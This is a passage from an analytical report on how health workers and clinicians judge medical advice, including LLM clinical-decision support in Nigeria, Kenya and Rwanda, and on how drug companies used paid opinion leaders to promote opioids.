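Interviews help explain why workers had given antibiotics to half of the children whose breathing was normal. *We might have been prescribing antibiotics to clients* (Ciccone, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 63 of the workers before and after the trial and interviews with 15 of them. Fourteen of the 15 described problems with counting breaths. Children grabbed the timer, wriggled, or started to cry and breathed faster. One worker said that when a fever might explain the fast breathing, she was unsure and gave amoxicillin anyway.

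The share of workers who agreed that it was better to prescribe an antibiotic when in doubt fell from 49 percent before the trial to 6 percent afterwards. The share who thought amoxicillin useful for every respiratory infection they saw fell from 63 to 27 percent. One worker said the test had made her realise that CHWs "might have been prescribing antibiotics" to people who would have recovered without them. Two said that parents came to trust the new approach after watching a child get well with no antibiotic. The workers may have given some of these answers to please the researchers, and they also received repeated training, so the changes can't all be attributed to the test.

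The workers may also have become too confident in the test. Before the trial, 75 percent thought that CHWs in Uganda overprescribed antibiotics. Afterwards only 15 percent did, although 71 percent of the children seen with the test had still received antibiotics. The researchers suggest that the workers felt, correctly, that they were now overprescribing less. But one worker believed the test was more accurate than a timer because it tested for an illness directly, when it actually measures inflammation, which malaria also raises. About half of the children had malaria.

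The cut-off was also uncertain. Rees and colleagues point out that the researchers took 40 milligrams from earlier studies and did not derive it from how such children fare without antibiotics. Only 12 percent of the children had levels above 80, the threshold in a similar Tanzanian study, so the workers would have treated far fewer children with that cut-off. The workers had learned to doubt their breath counts, but they could not check the new test and trusted it on the researchers' word. In this report's terms, the researchers were intermediaries and the workers were listeners.

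There is little evidence beyond these trials. *Involvement of community health workers in antimicrobial stewardship interventions and programmes*, a 2025 review, found only eight studies of CHWs' role in efforts to use antibiotics more carefully. The Ugandan workers also belonged to a well-established programme that had worked with the same researchers for ten years, and newer or less well-supported workers might not follow test results as closely.

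### Why recovery is weak evidence

One Ugandan worker said that antibiotics were helpful because children got well after taking them, and that this "shows that we are doing a great job". Most of the children would have got well anyway, though the worker's inference is a natural one.

In two trials that compared amoxicillin with a placebo, a dummy medicine, the drug helped a few children, but most of those who took it would have recovered without it. *Randomized trial of amoxicillin vs. placebo for pneumonia in Pakistan* (Jehan et al., 2020) followed 4,002 children with fast breathing in the slums of Karachi. Treatment failed in 2.6 percent of those on amoxicillin and 4.9 percent of those on placebo, so doctors had to treat about 44 children to prevent one failure. *Does 3-Day Course of Oral Amoxycillin Benefit Children of Non-Severe Pneumonia* (Awasthi et al., 2008) studied 1,671 children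 in India who also wheezed. Treatment failed in 19.9 percent of those on amoxicillin and 24.0 percent of those on placebo.

Suppose a worker wonders whether a medicine works as well as amoxicillin did in Karachi or does nothing. She should expect 97.4 percent of her patients to recover if it works and 95.1 percent if it does nothing. By Bayes' rule, each recovery multiplies the odds that it works by 0.974/0.951, or about 1.02. That is weaker evidence than even the lenient health worker's recommendation, which gave the listener almost no information and multiplied the odds by 1.06.

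Failures are more informative, but a single worker sees too few of them. The Ugandan workers typically saw 10 children a month, and about 45 percent of visits in their area were for a cough or fast breathing, so a typical worker would see roughly 54 such children a year. At Karachi's rates, a worker who gave all of them amoxicillin would see 1.4 treatment failures a year, and one who gave none of them an antibiotic would see 2.6, a difference of about one child. A worker who treats everyone also has no untreated children for comparison, so she doesn't know how many failures to expect without the medicine.

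This problem tends to make whatever the worker already does look right. If she never gave amoxicillin, about 95 percent of these children would still recover, and she could reasonably conclude that the drug was unnecessary. She would be wrong about the few it would have helped. To find out, she needs either a comparison group, as in Karachi, or a test that separates the children before she treats them, like the malaria test in Zambia. Workers who used that test saw feverish children test negative and then recover without antimalarials. The control workers almost never saw this because they gave the drugs to nearly everyone.

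### When experience produces expertise

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when people should trust experienced judgement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had studied firefighters and others who made good decisions quickly. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that observable signs predict what happens next, and the person must have spent a long time learning those signs through practice with timely feedback. They also agreed that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

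One story tells of an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself. He had plenty of practice and his predictions kept coming true, but this feedback was misleading about his skill at prediction.

A CHW who diagnoses pneumonia by counting breaths meets neither condition well. Fast breathing is only a weak sign of bacterial pneumonia, and the child usually recovers whether or not the diagnosis was right. More years of practice will give her more recoveries to remember and probably more confidence. She may learn other skills under much better conditions. When she tries to calm a frightened child or persuade a family to come for a vaccination, she soon sees whether she has succeeded. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals often have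 real expertise in only some parts of their work. Neighbours who have seen a CHW do the visible parts well may assume that she is equally good at diagnosis.

The tests in Zambia and Uganda gave workers a better sign to act on, and they did. It is less clear whether the workers' own judgement improved, because neither trial later took the test away to see whether they had become better at recognising malaria or bacterial infection without it.

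### From one patient to an error rate

A health worker who uses a chatbot faces the same problem when she judges its advice by results. If Mani Devi's newborn gained weight after the extra feeds, this would support the chatbot's answer, but only weakly if he was likely to start gaining anyway. If a chatbot wrongly advised antibiotics for colds, nearly every child would still recover, and the worker might well recommend the chatbot to her colleagues.

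The two cases differ in the remedy. A malaria test shows the worker within minutes whether the child in front of her has malaria. An AI system's reliability is how often it is right over many answers, so she can't judge it from a single one. If she checks one answer with a doctor and it proves right, she learns that this answer was safe to use but very little about whether the next one will be.

Suppose she checks 20 answers against a trustworthy source and all are correct. If the chatbot is wrong 3 percent of the time, roughly ASHABot's error rate when field staff tested it, she had a 54 percent chance of this result. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, she had a 12 percent chance. Her 20 checks therefore multiply the odds in favour of the better chatbot by about 4.5, as much as the strict health worker's recommendation did. But they multiply the odds of a 3 percent error rate over a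 6 percent one by only 1.9. For good evidence that the rate is below 3 percent, she would need about 100 correct answers in a row. The 20 workers in Salumbar sent ASHABot an average of 88 messages each in three and a half months, and they checked only some of the answers.

Several workers could reach 100 checks between them if somebody collected the results. Graham and colleagues found such a rate another way. They recorded the counts made by workers in northern Zambia, had experts repeat them, and found that about a third of the antibiotics were going to children without fast breathing. No worker could have discovered this from her own patients. Doctors could similarly mark a random sample of a chatbot's answers, including those the workers had accepted without question.

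A rate measured like this would apply only to the setting it came from. Nearly half of fevers in the Zambian valley were malaria, and a worker who relied on that experience after moving up to the plateau would have badly overestimated malaria's share of fevers there. Similarly, a chatbot's error rate when trained workers use it may not hold when mothers do.

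## How well health workers tell good AI advice from bad

A single health worker sees too few visible failures to measure a chatbot's error rate from her own patients. Her endorsement could still be good evidence of the chatbot's quality if she recognised bad answers when she read them. She would follow the good answers, reject the rest, and think less of a chatbot whose answers she often rejected. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether health workers in Nigeria can tell good answers from bad.

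### Advice on 660 patients in Kano

The researchers worked with 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in the city of Kano. These workers hold a three-year diploma, so they have far more training than India's ASHAs. They saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. For each patient, a worker took the history and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A large language model, which the researchers do not name, then commented on the plan, and the worker decided whether to revise it.

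A physician at the clinic then saw the same patient, made a separate plan and gave the treatment, so the AI's advice never affected anyone's care. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary tract infection to patients with matching symptoms. Afterwards the physician rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one came after the AI's comments. Until late February, a software error meant physicians always saw the unassisted plan first, so the researchers left those patients out of the ratings.

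After reading the AI's advice, the workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients, their diagnoses for 41 percent and their tests for 33 percent. They reported that the advice helped them provide better care in 95 percent of encounters and contained an error in 0.5 percent, or about three encounters. Of the 19 workers who answered an exit survey, 17 agreed that they trusted the advice.

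The physicians saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64 percent of the unassisted plans, and the AI's comments lowered that by about one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans lacked a medicine the patient needed, but the number of tests the physicians thought useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

The results for laboratory tests were also mixed. After the AI's comments, the workers ordered about 30 fewer malaria tests, and nearly all the dropped tests were for patients who turned out not to have malaria or had no result. They also added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, which found one case of each condition. Of the 49 patients the study's own testing found to have anaemia, 45 had no anaemia test in the workers' first plans and 44 had none in the revised plans. In one case, the AI advised a worker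 to treat for malaria only after a positive test. The worker instead deleted the test and kept the malaria drug, and the patient did have malaria.

A listener can't learn much from praise that a worker gives 95 percent of the time. The physicians judged the two plans equally harmful for 51 percent of patients, so by their standard the AI reduced harm for fewer than half. Even if the workers praised the AI every time it helped, they must also have praised it about 90 percent of the time when it didn't. The ratio of the first rate to the second, h/f, could then be no higher than about 1.1.

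### Which recommendations the workers followed

The workers might still have acted on the advice more selectively than what they said about it suggested. To check this, the researchers had another model, GPT-5, split the AI's comments into separate recommendations and compare each with the physician's plan. The AI recommended 3.76 changes per patient, of which 1.98 would have moved the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 1.32 would have moved it further away, and the rest would have done neither.

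The workers followed an average of 0.74 helpful recommendations and 0.44 unhelpful ones per patient, which was 37 percent of the helpful recommendations and 34 percent of the unhelpful ones, a ratio of 1.11. Excluding unclear recommendations, 60 percent of the AI's suggestions were helpful, compared with 62 percent of those the workers followed. Learning that a worker had followed a piece of advice would therefore give someone almost no extra reason to believe it.

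The ratio varied a lot with the kind of recommendation, as these figures calculated from Abaluck and colleagues' counts show.

| Recommendation about | Share that was helpful | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 50% | 52% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Laboratory tests | 40% | 48% | 45% | 1.1 |
| Care advice | 57% | 34% | 11% | 2.9 |
| History and examination | 63% | 24% | 23% | 1.1 |
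| All | 53% | 37% | 34% | 1.1 |

The workers were fairly selective about prescriptions and more so about care advice, though the 2.9 is based on only about a dozen unhelpful suggestions that they followed. Their overall ratio is low partly because they followed 45 percent of the suggestions about tests, which were the least likely to be helpful, but only 22 percent of those about history and examination, which were the most likely. Adding a test to a form takes less effort than going back to question a patient, and in this study nobody had to pay for the extra test.

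In these figures, the physician's plan counts as correct. Some recommendations that departed from it were probably good, and GPT-5 probably misclassified others. Random mistakes of this sort pull the ratio towards 1, so the workers may have been somewhat more selective than the table suggests.

Some of the bad advice stemmed from the workers' notes. When the researchers replaced each worker's description of the patient with the physician's and ran the AI again, helpful recommendations about tests rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and unhelpful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Better notes solved only a small part of the problem, since the AI still made more than one unhelpful recommendation per patient overall. A worker who never asked about a symptom would also have trouble noticing that the AI's advice ignores it.

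### Stated trust and actual decisions

When they left the study, 10 of 18 workers agreed that the AI had made errors, although the whole group had reported only about three during the encounters. Workers had to write an explanation for each error they reported, and Abaluck and colleagues suspect that this discouraged reporting. A clinic manager who counted the error reports would have thought the AI nearly perfect, but could have learned otherwise by asking the workers in private.

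People may also accept an answer they trust less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 fictional cases with recommendations drafted by GPT-4, 10 of them right and 11 deliberately wrong. The participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was correct.

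On average, participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 50 percent of them and 84 percent of the right ones. They were therefore about 1.7 times as likely to accept a right recommendation as a wrong one. That ratio is better than in Kano, but these participants had all the relevant facts on one screen and received feedback after every case. Even with these advantages, four in ten of the recommendations they accepted were wrong.

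The Kano workers turned down about two thirds of the AI's suggestions, but they turned down good ones nearly as often as bad ones. Automation bias, researchers' term for the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for other evidence, therefore doesn't describe them very well.

### Why academic reviewers were more impressed

Abaluck and colleagues also asked three academic doctors in Kano to review the written notes for 59 of the patients, with two doctors on each case. These reviewers found errors in 63 percent of the unassisted plans, and the AI's comments lowered that by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers chose cases where the physician had rated the harm as high or had seen a large difference between the two plans, so the 59 were not typical.

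The disagreement seems to have been mainly about high blood pressure. The AI prompted workers to act on it, and the academic reviewers gave this much more credit than the physicians did. The reviewers had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. But the physicians had met the patients, and may have thought that treating blood pressure wouldn't work or wouldn't help with the complaint that brought the patients in. The clinics seem to have shared the physicians' priorities. The AI's instructions, which included the clinics' guidelines, described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition.

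Reviewers are also likely to favor AI-assisted notes for a more general reason. A reviewer can see whether a note is complete and consistent, but not what the worker failed to ask. The AI works from the same note, so it can fix the faults a reviewer would notice and miss those that only the patient could reveal. A supervisor who judges a chatbot by reading case notes will therefore tend to think better of it than someone who examines the patients.

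### Harmful advice in Kenyan records

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of doctors review 1,469 consultations from 2024 in which clinicians in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County had asked GPT-4o for advice. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe without being physicians. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses (7.8 percent). In 67 of those cases (58 percent), the final notes fully or partly reflected that advice.

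The panel also found 118 cases in which the AI's advice had removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's first draft. The researchers calculated that these were 22 percent of the occasions when the AI gave helpful advice, and concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. If they are right, h/f would be about 0.4, and a patient should trust AI advice less after hearing that a clinician had adopted it.

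The two percentages are not comparable, however. The 22 percent appears to be a share of all 547 records whose first draft contained a risk, including those where the AI said nothing useful about it. The panel counted 362 cases in which the clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful guidance. Adding the 118 successes gives 480 cases with helpful guidance, so the rate should be about 25 percent, which is a small correction.

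A larger problem is that the researchers counted beneficial advice as adopted only if the clinician changed the draft, but counted harmful advice as adopted if it appeared in the final note, even if the clinician had written the same thing before consulting the AI. When they re-examined the 37 most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the draft.

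A clinician who never reads the AI's advice could still appear to prefer bad advice to good. If she drafts a wrong prescription and the AI endorses it, her final note will match the harmful advice. If the AI corrects it, she will appear to have ignored helpful advice. Clinicians made no changes because of the AI in 62 percent of the consultations, so this effect could account for much of the gap between 58 and 22 percent.

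The AI's agreement may still have done harm by reassuring a clinician who would otherwise have reconsidered, but the researchers can't tell from the records. The AI clearly influenced at least some decisions, including one in which a clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed antibiotics inappropriately. To measure selectivity properly, the researchers would need to look only at advice that differed from the draft, as the Kano study did.

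Clinicians neglected good advice in 362 cases and adopted bad advice in at most 67. Some of the AI's mistakes were easy for a local clinician to catch. It read "FGC", meaning fair general condition, as female genital circumcision, and it flagged an oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, though this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. It is much harder to notice when the AI fails to mention a diagnosis.

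### Better notes, similar outcomes

The same network of clinics later ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave 52 clinical officers access to a newer version of the tool, which ran the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, while 51 others worked without it. The AI now read the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. The main outcome was how many patients had a treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

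Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0 percent). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible, perhaps five fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

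Doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the records rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher when the clinician had the AI. As in Kano, the improvement was clearer in the records than in patients' outcomes. The clinicians could hardly have noticed a difference in outcomes, since each saw about 90 patients in the trial and about two treatment failures.

The trial also provides evidence about excessive distrust. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 consultations in which the AI had shown a red signal, meaning it had detected a serious problem. They rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 percent of these cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 percent. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of cases, partly followed it in 57 percent and ignored it in 23 percent. The panel thought 72 percent of the clinicians' decisions were unjustified.

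That is 716 unjustified decisions, and clinicians had ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases. So in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions, the clinician had followed at least part of the advice. Because so little of the advice was unsafe, the most common fault was probably following good advice only in part. However, the panel, like the academic reviewers in Kano, worked from records and had not met the patients.

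### When distrust is the mistake

Whether a health worker should distrust an AI system also depends on whom she would ask instead. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda. General practitioners, senior nurses and five models (Gemini-2-Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B) answered them. Experts then scored the answers to 506 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria.

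All five models scored higher than the clinicians on every criterion. Gemini-2 and GPT-4o did best, averaging about 4.5, and Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, except for Meditron, which produced nothing usable in it. If these scores are a fair guide, a community health worker who asks the local nurse instead of a chatbot will usually get a worse answer. The worker in Salumbar who believed her supervisor over ASHABot about iron tablets made this kind of mistake.

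The scores probably overstate the models' performance somewhat. The clinicians lost points for omissions in their short answers, and the evaluators seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured ones, though a short answer may be all a CHW needs at the bedside. The researchers had also trained the CHWs to describe each case fully, and nurses removed about a fifth of the questions for reasons such as missing information. In Kano, by contrast, the AI had to work from whatever the health worker had written down. The study involved no patients, so it can't show whether anyone would have been better off.

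Of these studies, only the Rwandan one involved CHWs with short training, and it tested the quality of the answers, not whether the CHWs could recognise it. The evidence on how well health workers tell good advice from bad comes from people with at least a three-year diploma. CHWs know less medicine, so they are probably no better at spotting a wrong clinical answer, though they may know more about what a particular family can afford or will agree to.

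### Whether clinical training helps

People with more medical knowledge have more to check an answer against. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of skin conditions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. The study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, involved 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Image-recognition models proposed the diagnoses, and for some participants GPT-4V, a language model that also processes images, added a plain-language explanation.

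The lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of them correctly. With GPT-4V's explanations, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With only a prediction, it rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. The explanations made people follow the AI more in both cases, but not more selectively.

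Lay people still gained overall, because the AI was usually right. If the same effects held for an AI that was right less than about 61 percent of the time, its explained advice would leave lay people worse off than no advice. The participants would not have been able to tell from their own judgement that the AI's accuracy had fallen below that level.

The physicians had the harder task of naming the condition from a photograph without a list of options. Their accuracy improved with the AI's help and did not fall when the AI was wrong. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, medical students who did the same task were noticeably more likely than experienced physicians to defer to wrong advice. This supports the idea that clinical experience helps people resist an AI's errors.

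But the physicians' resistance to wrong advice is less impressive than it seems, because without help their first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time. Wrong advice could therefore lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. The lay people chose between two options and started at about 70 percent, so their accuracy could drop much more. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have shown no loss of accuracy. The comparison with students is more convincing because both groups did the same task.

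Training can also make people reject good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of physicians using AI, describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 percent, so the physicians evidently failed to use much of the help it could have given them. Agweyu and colleagues cite a similar result from a Google study with simulated patients. Nurse practitioners and physician associates seemed to do better with an AI system's help than more highly trained primary care physicians, who were more confident in their own diagnoses but no more accurate.

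Teaching people about AI is no substitute for medical knowledge. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice still misled physicians who had training in AI literacy. People may also lose the knowledge they use to check an AI as they come to depend on it. In one study, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before they began using it routinely, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterward. The study only compared results before and after, so something else may have caused the decline.

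### Judging before seeing the advice

People may check advice better if they have already committed to an answer. Yan (2026) tested this in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. In the study, 240 trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading AI advice treated the student's silence as a lack of engagement.

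Yan drafted recommendations with GPT-4 and edited them so that half were sound and half contained a plausible error. One group of trainees recorded an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, a second saw it first, and a third worked without AI. The trainees who answered first ended up with the misleading plan and reason 25.8 percent of the time, compared with 46.8 percent for those who saw the advice first. The two groups agreed with the sound advice about equally often, 65.2 and 66.2 percent of the time.

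Judging first therefore raised the ratio of sound to misleading advice in the trainees' final answers from about 1.4 to 2.5. Some trainees would have chosen the same answers without any advice, so the ratio reflects their own knowledge as well as their response to the AI. Because the trainees were randomly assigned, the difference between the groups probably comes from the order. People who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a correction, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect of this kind.

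In the dermatology study, Xu and colleagues found that both lay people and physicians did worse with wrong AI advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians deferred to the AI especially strongly when its explanation came first.

But judging first is not enough by itself. The Kano workers drafted a full plan for every patient before they saw the AI's comments, and their ratio was still only 1.11. The trainee teachers had all the evidence in front of them, so rereading the scenario could expose the error. A health worker with an incomplete history has less evidence to check the AI's advice against. Her first draft may protect her from an AI that contradicts what she knows, but it can't help much when the error involves facts she never learned.

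### Is scepticism rational?

Health workers have some good reasons to ignore AI advice. Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians in the Kenyan network lost confidence in the tool when its responses did not suit their clinics, and that its poor recommendations often involved tests or medicines the clinics did not have. The clinician has also met the patient and is responsible if something goes wrong. A health worker who can't tell good advice from bad may do best to follow little of it when bad advice is common or dangerous.

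The strength of this argument depends on how good the advice is. In Kano, the AI made about 1.5 helpful recommendations for every unhelpful one. A worker who couldn't tell them apart should have ignored them all only if the average unhelpful one did more than 1.5 times as much harm as the average helpful one did good, which is quite possible in medicine. For the red signals in Kenya, the panel's ratings imply about 22 appropriate pieces of advice for every unsafe or inappropriate one. Ignoring all of them would make sense only if the average bad one did more than 22 times as much harm as the average good one did good, which is hard to believe when most of the clinic's patients had minor illnesses that soon passed.

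The opposing view, that health workers are sceptical because nobody has trained them to use AI properly, fits the clinicians' neglect of sound warnings in Kenya. But the Kano results show that the content of the training matters. The researchers there taught workers to treat the AI's comments as potentially flawed and to adopt only those they agreed with. The workers ignored most of the comments, with very little selectivity. A general warning tends to make people follow both good and bad advice less often, and if both rates fall in proportion, h/f doesn't change.

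A specific warning could make workers more selective. If the Kano workers had been told to ignore the AI's suggestions about laboratory tests, and had done so but otherwise behaved the same, they would have followed 28 percent of its helpful recommendations and 17 percent of its unhelpful ones. The ratio between those rates would have risen from 1.1 to 1.7. They would have lost some useful suggestions, including some to drop needless malaria tests. But no worker could have worked out this rule from her own 25 to 40 patients. Researchers needed a physician's separate plan for each of 660 patients to show that the AI's advice was most likely to be wrong when it was about tests.

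## What the intermediary gains by vouching

An intermediary who can tell a good system from a bad one may still recommend both if she gains by it. The gain may be money, status, or the goodwill of somebody she depends on. She may lie, she may come to believe what suits her, or a company may have picked her because she already believed it. Any of these can raise f, the share of unreliable systems that she endorses, and then listeners learn less from her endorsement. The best-documented case is the marketing of prescription opioids in the United States, because lawsuits made many of the companies' internal papers public.

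### How drug companies chose their opinion leaders

The drug industry took the idea of the opinion leader directly from sociologists. In the early 1950s Pfizer funded Elihu Katz and others to study how doctors took up the antibiotic tetracycline. According to *Possession*, a book chapter on the industry's use of opinion leaders, the researchers advised Pfizer to use them systematically, and Pfizer paid the researchers not to publish the results in medical journals so it could get ahead of its competitors. Companies now call doctors and researchers whose views influence other doctors "key opinion leaders".

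*Pharmaceutical industry use of key opinion leaders to market prescription opioids* (Gac, Tavares and colleagues, 2024) reviews 503 documents from an Oklahoma lawsuit and draws mainly on the 15 that describe companies' work with opinion leaders most fully. In a 2005 draft presentation, staff at Cephalon, which sold a fentanyl product called Actiq, explained that this work mattered because peers were the main reason doctors changed what they prescribed, and fewer than 100 opinion leaders influenced hundreds of prescribers.

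The companies first had to find these people. In 2004 Janssen, which made the fentanyl patch Duragesic, surveyed 1,000 doctors about who influenced their prescribing. The doctors named 886 people, few of them more than once. The survey targeted the doctors who prescribed the most Duragesic, so Janssen learned who influenced them.

The companies then sorted opinion leaders into groups. Cephalon had two, which it called "good eggs" and "bad eggs". In a 2002 email, a Janssen employee divided opinion leaders into advocates, neutrals and opponents. A neutral might feel friendly towards Janssen but never mention opioids in talks. An opponent might keep sales representatives out of a department or "get hysterical" about opioid abuse. Advocates could present balanced and fair material, but they also dispelled "myths" about opioids and told the company about forthcoming publications. The employee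 warned colleagues not to judge whether someone was a supporter or an opponent by how pleasant they were.

Insys, which sold a fentanyl spray for cancer pain, studied the people it might recruit. *Evaluation of the strategies opioid manufacturers used to recruit health professionals* (Lee, Tsui and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a profile that describes one doctor as easygoing, very approachable and highly respected by other physicians. The profile lists religion as the doctor's "hot button" and records that the doctor did not speak for competitors.

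Meetings, training and fees came next. Janssen's 2004 plan for Duragesic set aside $360,000 for a map and database of its relationships with opinion leaders, and $1.3 million for programmes to get their advice. At an advisory meeting in 2001, Janssen asked whether to discuss the patch's potential for abuse, and the doctors unanimously said no. They thought discussing it would be bad for patients and for this class of drugs. They may well have been sincere, since the meeting's summary describes a worry that fear of opioids was leaving patients in pain.

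Under his contract with Cephalon, one pain specialist did not have to deliver any promotional message. *Possession* reports that, in practice, doctors who speak for drug companies have to use the company's slides unchanged, and they learn scripted answers to common questions. The specialist received about $49,000 from Janssen in 2014 and $240,000 from drug companies altogether.

Companies also checked whether the talks worked. A former sales representative recalled that her company tracked prescriptions before and after a talk and did not invite back speakers who had too little effect. A study by the drug company Merck found that meetings led by opinion leaders had almost twice the return of those led by sales representatives.

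Some opinion leaders also lent their names to articles. Bernisson and Sismondo, in *Promoting opioids, a story about how to influence medical science and opinions*, found 876 relevant contracts in the records of Mallinckrodt, which at one time sold nearly 40 percent of the prescription opioids in the United States. In 2013 the company hired a communications firm to produce six conference abstracts, five of which already had titles, though none had an author. *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* traces 15 scientific articles through 3,666 documents that used them to support five inaccurate claims, including that opioids are rarely addictive and that no dose is too high.

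### Why sincerity doesn't help

Some of the speakers did sell their opinions. A former Insys employee recalled her sales director explaining that the speaker programme existed to pay doctors for writing prescriptions, and a jury convicted Insys executives of racketeering conspiracy in 2019. But a company can get the same praise from honest doctors.

Suppose 100 pain specialists are each as good a judge as the strict health worker described earlier, so that 90 of them would approve of a reliable drug and 20 would approve of an unreliable one. The company wants ten speakers, and it hires them from the 90 if its drug is reliable and from the 20 if it isn't. Either way, a doctor who goes to the talks hears ten respected specialists sincerely recommend the drug, and none of them changed their opinion because of the fee. A specialist picked at random would have a ratio h/f of 4.5. For the hired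 speakers, h and f are both 1, so the ratio is 1 and the talks give the doctor no evidence about whether the drug is reliable.

I think a company's selection of specialists who already favor its AI matters more than bribery for judging endorsements. Listeners usually judge a speaker by whether she believes what she is saying, and these specialists do. Listeners would need to know how many specialists the company passed over, and why.

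### Payments and prescriptions

Fees and meals may also change what the recipients themselves do. In a 2018 study summarised by NEJM Clinician, Hadland and colleagues matched a public record of drug companies' payments in 2014 with opioid prescriptions in 2015 under Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. Of nearly 370,000 doctors who prescribed opioids, 7 percent had received payments related to opioids, not counting research funding. The payments averaged only about $350, and nearly all of these doctors had received meals. According to The Hospitalist, payment was associated with about 9.3 percent more opioid claims in the following year. Opioid prescriptions fell slightly overall but rose among the paid doctors.

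Meals from sales representatives probably affect opioid prescribing much less than the raw figures suggest. Doctors who received two meals wrote an average of 200 opioid prescriptions the next year, and those who received more than ten wrote about 800. Yet MDedge's *Marketing perks increased opioid prescriptions* reports an estimated increase of only 0.7 percent in claims for each meal. At that rate, ten extra meals would add about 7 percent, but the actual difference was 300 percent. Something else must explain most of the gap, most likely that sales representatives took the heaviest prescribers to lunch. The researchers acknowledged this possibility.

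Other researchers have tried to separate the two directions. Zezza and Bachhuber (2018), in *Payments from drug companies to physicians are associated with higher volume*, matched doctors who began receiving opioid payments in 2014 or 2015 with unpaid doctors of the same specialty and state whose opioid prescriptions had cost similar amounts beforehand. They compared the changes in each group's prescribing and found that payment was associated with prescribing more opioids and more expensive ones. This design removes the effect of any constant difference between the doctors, but it can't rule out that companies noticed which doctors were about to prescribe more, for example because a pain clinic was expanding.

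The estimates also depend on what else researchers adjust for. *Bias amplification in the g-computation algorithm for time-varying treatments* compares opioid prescribing in 2018 among 250,944 doctors by whether they had received opioid payments in 2016 and 2017. Doctors paid only in 2017 prescribed 7.4 percent more than unpaid doctors. Adjusting for payments for other drugs reduced the difference to 3.6 percent. For doctors paid in both years, it fell less, from 16.0 to 13.5 percent.

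*Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* (Gharbia, Iladiva and colleagues, 2026) covers ten American studies, none of them experiments, with 44 comparisons in total. In 38, doctors with industry payments or contacts prescribed more opioids or spent more on them. In the other six, prescribing was lower at institutions that had restricted marketing. These six are useful evidence because they don't depend on which doctors accept payments or contacts, though institutions that restrict marketing may also be more careful about opioids in other ways.

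Drug company payments may affect even doctors who never receive them. Agha and Zeltzer (2019) studied anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots, and found that companies tended to pay doctors with many professional connections. After the payments, those doctors' peers prescribed the promoted drug about 2 percent more. The increase is small for each peer, but the total effect is larger because a well-connected doctor has many peers.

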